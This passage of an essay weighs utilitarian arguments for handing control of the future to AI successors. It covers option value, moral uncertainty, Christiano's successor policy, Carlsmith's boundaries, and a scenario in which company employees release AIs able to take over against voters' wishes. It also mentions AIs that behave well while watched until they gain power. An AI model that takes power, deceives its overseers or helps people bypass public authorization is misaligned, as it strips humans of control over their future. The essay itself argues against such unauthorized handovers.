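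Barnett allows that someone could make a properly utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would feel nothing, cause immense suffering or care less than humans about total welfare. Shah's argument about redrawing values is one such case, but Barnett says he has seen few rigorous ones. A reader objected that Barnett hadn't shown that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, and couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse, and that it is best to suspend judgement.

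But suspending judgement can be a reason to wait. Suppose a human future is worth 1 and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, so the two are worth the same on average. If people can find out which AI future they would get, they can hand over power only if it is worth 2 and otherwise keep the human future. Waiting then has an expected value of 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The extra 0.5 is *option value*, the value of being able to choose later with better information, and a utilitarian who gives humans no special weight has reason to want it.

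### Whether people would use the option

One reader of Barnett's 2024 post argued for alignment work on the grounds that if AIs turn out to be moral patients whose spread would be good, humans who are still in charge can let them spread. Barnett answered that this arbitrarily prioritizes the human species' values. He thinks the present generation will lose control anyway, either to AIs or to its own descendants, so nobody can simply keep the choice open. Greenblatt pointed out that the value of keeping it open depends on future decision-makers sharing enough of your outlook and choosing reasonably, and Barnett agreed.

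Let *q* be the chance that people would hand over power if they learned that doing so was better. In the example, waiting is worth 1 + 0.5*q*. If people would never step aside, *q* is zero and the option adds nothing. If a human future is worth only 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 + 0.6*q*. Handing over immediately is worth 1 on average, so waiting is better only if *q* is above one third.

A handover to AIs may be impossible to reverse, which counts in favour of waiting, but human control might become permanent too. Holden Karnofsky, who works on strategy at the AI company Anthropic, raises this worry in an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, a forum post on how AI safety work could backfire. He says alignment might keep humans, whom he describes as intellectually unsophisticated, in charge of the universe forever, imposing their bad ideas on it. In that world, *q* would be close to zero.

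In surveys, most adults prioritize humans even over beings with greater mental ability, so *q* is probably not high today. A utilitarian who relies on the option therefore has to hope that people will change their minds.

### Does reflection lead to equal concern?

Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics*, looks for moral views that people will still approve of after much more thought. Common sense once approved of slavery and of fathers beating their wives and children, so he doubts that today's common sense is reliable. He suggests working from a few principles that have survived much scrutiny. These include *sentientism*, the view that any being that can feel pleasure and suffering counts, and what he calls *thin utilitarianism*, which requires consistent weights for comparing any two benefits.

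He bases thin utilitarianism on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that both the individuals and a judge who chooses on their behalf obey the standard rules for rational choice under risk. He also assumed that the judge prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and is indifferent whenever everyone is. He showed that the judge must then rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

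Harsanyi's theorem allows unequal weights. A judge who gave her own child a weight of ten and everyone else a weight of one would satisfy all the conditions, so equal concern needs a separate argument. The theorem also applies only to a fixed group of people, so it doesn't settle whether to create new ones. Someone could therefore accept the theorem and still care more about humans and refuse to be replaced.

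Karnofsky also cites Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832. Bentham supported equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts long before most people did. This is some evidence that utilitarian reasoning can correct the prejudices of its time. But we may remember mainly the utilitarians whose causes won. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who was also a utilitarian, attacked Mill's defence of women's rights. The argument also risks circularity, because people use the values they now hold to judge that Bentham was ahead of his time.

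*The Narrowing Circle*, by the blogger Gwern, challenges the idea that moral concern has steadily expanded. People once gave great weight to gods, sacred places and the dead. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely to pray for his soul. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for him. Gwern adds that factory farms treat animals terribly, and that American prisons keep tens of thousands of men in solitary confinement. If we count only the beings whose position improved, we are bound to find progress. Gwern asks whether we should describe the circle of moral concern as shifting rather than expanding.

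Some of these examples reflect changed beliefs about facts. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that nobody is humane for setting no mousetraps if he thinks there are no mice. Similarly, people who stop sacrificing to Pan because they think he doesn't exist haven't become less kind. Neglecting gods even fits the utilitarian standard, which counts only beings with welfare. Wykeham is a harder case, because nobody doubts that he existed or what he wanted, and on some preference views the missing prayers make his life worse. The animals and prisoners are the strongest evidence against convergence on equal concern, since everyone agrees that they exist and few people deny that they can suffer.

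People also don't need to agree completely for a good future to be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, starts from the claim that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Such a future could still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to make them.

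Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will pursue the same goals. If there are moral truths, they might be so alien that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who begin with different values are unlikely to end up with the same very specific goals. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. A minority that cares about doing good could offer others what they want in exchange for resources that matter more to the minority. But trade also makes threats possible. Someone indifferent to suffering could threaten to create a billion miserable minds unless the utilitarians give him what he wants, and the more they cared, the more he could extract from them.

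The evidence makes it reasonable to expect some people to become more impartial. For example, participants in *Population Ethical Intuitions* moved towards preferring the better total when they reflected. But the evidence is too weak to support a plan that works only if nearly everyone becomes more impartial. Option value is more secure if people keep several ways of changing course, so that a minority with a good argument can still persuade others or bargain with them.

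### Being unsure which standard is right

A reader of all these arguments may still be unsure whether to judge by the utilitarian standard. Philosophers call this *moral uncertainty*. It differs from uncertainty about facts, such as whether a machine is conscious, because a person could know all the facts about a change and still be unsure whether it was good.

One response is to multiply the value each moral theory assigns to an option by the theory's *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and add the results. Suppose a minister can hand the whole future to super-beneficiaries. She gives a credence of 10% to the utilitarian standard and 90% to a view on which she owes her loyalty to humanity. The handover is worth 1,000,000 units by the utilitarian standard and −1,000 by the loyal view. Its expected value is 100,000 − 900, or 99,100, so by this method she should go ahead.

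She should go ahead even if her credence in the utilitarian standard is only one in a thousand, because the expected value, 1,000 − 999, is still positive. She would be ending humanity for a theory she is 99.9% sure is false. The theory with the largest stakes tends to determine the decision, and the stakes are very large under the utilitarian standard because it adds up welfare across galaxies.

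This result depends on the exchange rate between theories, and nobody knows how to set one. If the end of humanity were worth −10,000,000 on the loyal view, the handover would look terrible at a 10% credence in the utilitarian view. The minister could instead rescale each theory so that its best option is always worth 1 and its worst −1. The handover is then worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, so she refuses. But this method assumes that the stakes of any decision are equal under every theory, which is false when an outcome is a catastrophe under one theory and a minor nuisance under another.

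Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested imagining a *moral parliament* instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, so the utilitarian standard, at 10% credence, would get ten seats out of a hundred. The delegates bargain and then vote. They act as though each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so that the majority doesn't ignore everyone else, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The ten utilitarian delegates can't take over by claiming that the stakes are enormous, but they can trade votes on matters they care little about for votes on those they care about most.

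The ten utilitarian delegates might give up any claim to the Earth in return for most of the distant galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom's division of resources, in which humans keep a ten-thousandth, is an extreme example of this bargain. Dividing everything in proportion to credence would give the utilitarian standard a tenth of the Earth and a tenth of the galaxies, which is fair in one sense but wasteful if the other delegates have little use for distant galaxies.

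Some decisions can't be divided in this way, such as whether a government delays a particular AI system by a year. The delegates can still trade across decisions, for instance by accepting a delay in exchange for laws against mistreating digital minds. They can't compromise after an irreversible loss, so most of them would probably want to avoid one.

Karnofsky divides his ethics by subject. He is willing to use utilitarian reasoning to decide where to donate, but not to override his rules against deceiving people and breaking his word. This approach is easier to follow than a moral parliament, but it needs a further rule for deciding which kind of reasoning applies to which subject, and a decision about humanity's survival doesn't look much like a decision about donations.

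### Successors that would do the same for others

Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs might be at least slightly kind to humans, rejects the idea that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants do. He says that comparing AIs to corporations is as accurate as comparing them to children, and that nobody hopes PepsiCo will spread through the universe maximising profit. But he also gives a reason people might sometimes hand power to successors with values unlike theirs.

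He imagines humans who can simulate an Earth and let evolution run until it produces an intelligent civilisation. If the humans expect to fail at building AI that shares their values, they could tell the simulated people about the real world and let them take over. They should do this only if those people are decent, which includes being willing to make the same offer to a civilisation like ours.

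If many civilisations face this problem and follow this policy, those that fail can pass control to others that would have done the same for them. Humans might give up their part of the universe while strangers elsewhere give theirs to beings like humans. Everyone who follows the policy could do better by their own values than if each accepted only successors who shared those values exactly. Christiano also finds the golden rule very compelling, so he has a moral reason to follow the policy as well as a strategic one.

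The policy requires careful checking. A civilisation that handed power to anybody who asked would be no better than one that chose a successor at random. Readers of Christiano's proposal thought it might be very hard to predict whether simulated aliens would pass the test, since their behaviour would depend on their own predictions about others. The aliens might also realise that someone was watching and behave well until they had power. Christiano thought that observers who could rerun evolution many times might learn enough by watching the aliens in many different situations.

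A more basic doubt is whether anything we do could affect what distant civilisations do. Some decision theorists think that if others reason as you do, you should choose as if you were choosing for all of them. Someone who rejects this can't rely on the strategic reason, only on the golden rule. Christiano cares about whether successors would cooperate with strangers, which neither standard directly measures, so the successors he favours needn't be the happiest available.

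### Paperclips in the back garden

Cooperation also matters between agents who already share a world. "Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI that would kill everyone to make paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, kill everyone too, since human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

Carlsmith argues that human ethics includes rules for living with people who want different things, as well as preferences about how matter is used. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on making paperclips, which they pile up in their gardens. Their neighbours may find this pointless, just as they may find stamp collecting or trashy television pointless, but in a liberal society they have no right to seize the paperclips and put the metal to better use. Carlsmith calls a wish about what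 other people do in their own space a *meddling preference*, and a utilitarian has such preferences about everyone's space.

Suppose the sect grows rich by honest trade and will soon control most of the galaxies, while everyone else keeps an ample place to live. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste for the sect to turn nearly all reachable resources into paperclips. But he thinks this is very different from murder or theft, and that people may compete with the sect for unclaimed galaxies without treating its members as invaders. People may defend themselves with force against an AI that tries to kill them, but an AI doesn't become an aggressor by peacefully wanting different things.

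These boundaries have limits. People may not torture a child in their own living room, and for the same reason they may not torture a digital mind on their own computer. Carlsmith also thinks that AIs who are moral patients and already share the world with humans should plausibly have some say in its future. Excluding them only because they aren't human would be speciesism, and excluding them because their values are different could justify excluding many humans too.

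A utilitarian may agree to respect boundaries because peaceful societies have more welfare than violent ones. That reason weakens when one side is strong enough not to need anyone's cooperation, which is when the other side most needs protection. Someone who values respecting boundaries for its own sake still has the same reason to do so.

But boundaries don't protect most of what people value about the future. The farmers in the valley lost their way of life even though nobody crossed their boundaries. The rules also give little guidance on which new beings to create or who owns an empty galaxy.

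### Who gets to decide

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) objects that a few utilitarians at AI companies could impose their standard on a public that rejects it. In the essay's main example, voters decide to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarian employees think this will deprive future AIs of too much welfare, so they are tempted to release AIs that can take over. They could do this without wanting anyone to die if they saw human extinction as an acceptable risk.

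The essay cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe better without us. He estimates that about 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are his own estimates, not survey results. Even if they are right, someone can be comfortable with an outcome and still be unwilling to bring it about against other people's wishes.

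AI Frontiers also infers utilitarian influence from links between AI companies and effective altruism, citing Karnofsky as an example. But Karnofsky, in his essay on ethics, rejects the attitude that the ends justify the means. Such links are weak evidence about what any particular person would do.

The objection applies even if the utilitarian standard is correct. An official who is right that a new dam would do more good than harm may still have no authority to flood a village for it. The employees would also be deciding for billions of people who can't check their forecasts about the welfare of AIs, and if the forecasts were wrong, there might be nobody left to correct them.

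In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion that attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, one participant replies that utilitarians can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs might have no welfare or live miserably. Another says that an AI with the wrong goals won't maximise anyone's welfare, so even someone who wants blissful successors needs to solve alignment first. A third is less certain, since a misaligned AI might still do very well at making itself happy. The first two replies suggest that a reckless handover would be foolish by the utilitarian standard, but they would be weaker if the employees became confident that the AIs were conscious, happy and well designed.

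Another reply is that the essay treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartial ethics implied about slavery. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a majority can't be mistaken. It also raises a harder question about whether a majority vote is legitimate, because enslaved people couldn't vote. If AIs were moral patients, a vote among humans would also exclude some of those with the most at stake. Eigenism, the essay's alternative, would let people give most AIs very little weight.

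But even if a vote leaves out the AIs, a handful of employees aren't entitled to vote on their behalf. Nobody chose the employees to represent the AIs, and they may have built the AIs whose interests they claim to know. A utilitarian should also consider who else would use the same permission. If employees may override the public whenever they are sure they are right, so may a colleague who thinks the fittest beings should inherit the universe, whether or not those beings enjoy their lives.

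The essay suggests that the government could eventually block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. That would punish people for their moral view, even though many of them don't want to force it on anyone. A rule against releasing dangerous systems without authorization would stop both the utilitarian employees and their colleague, and they could all still argue for their views in public.
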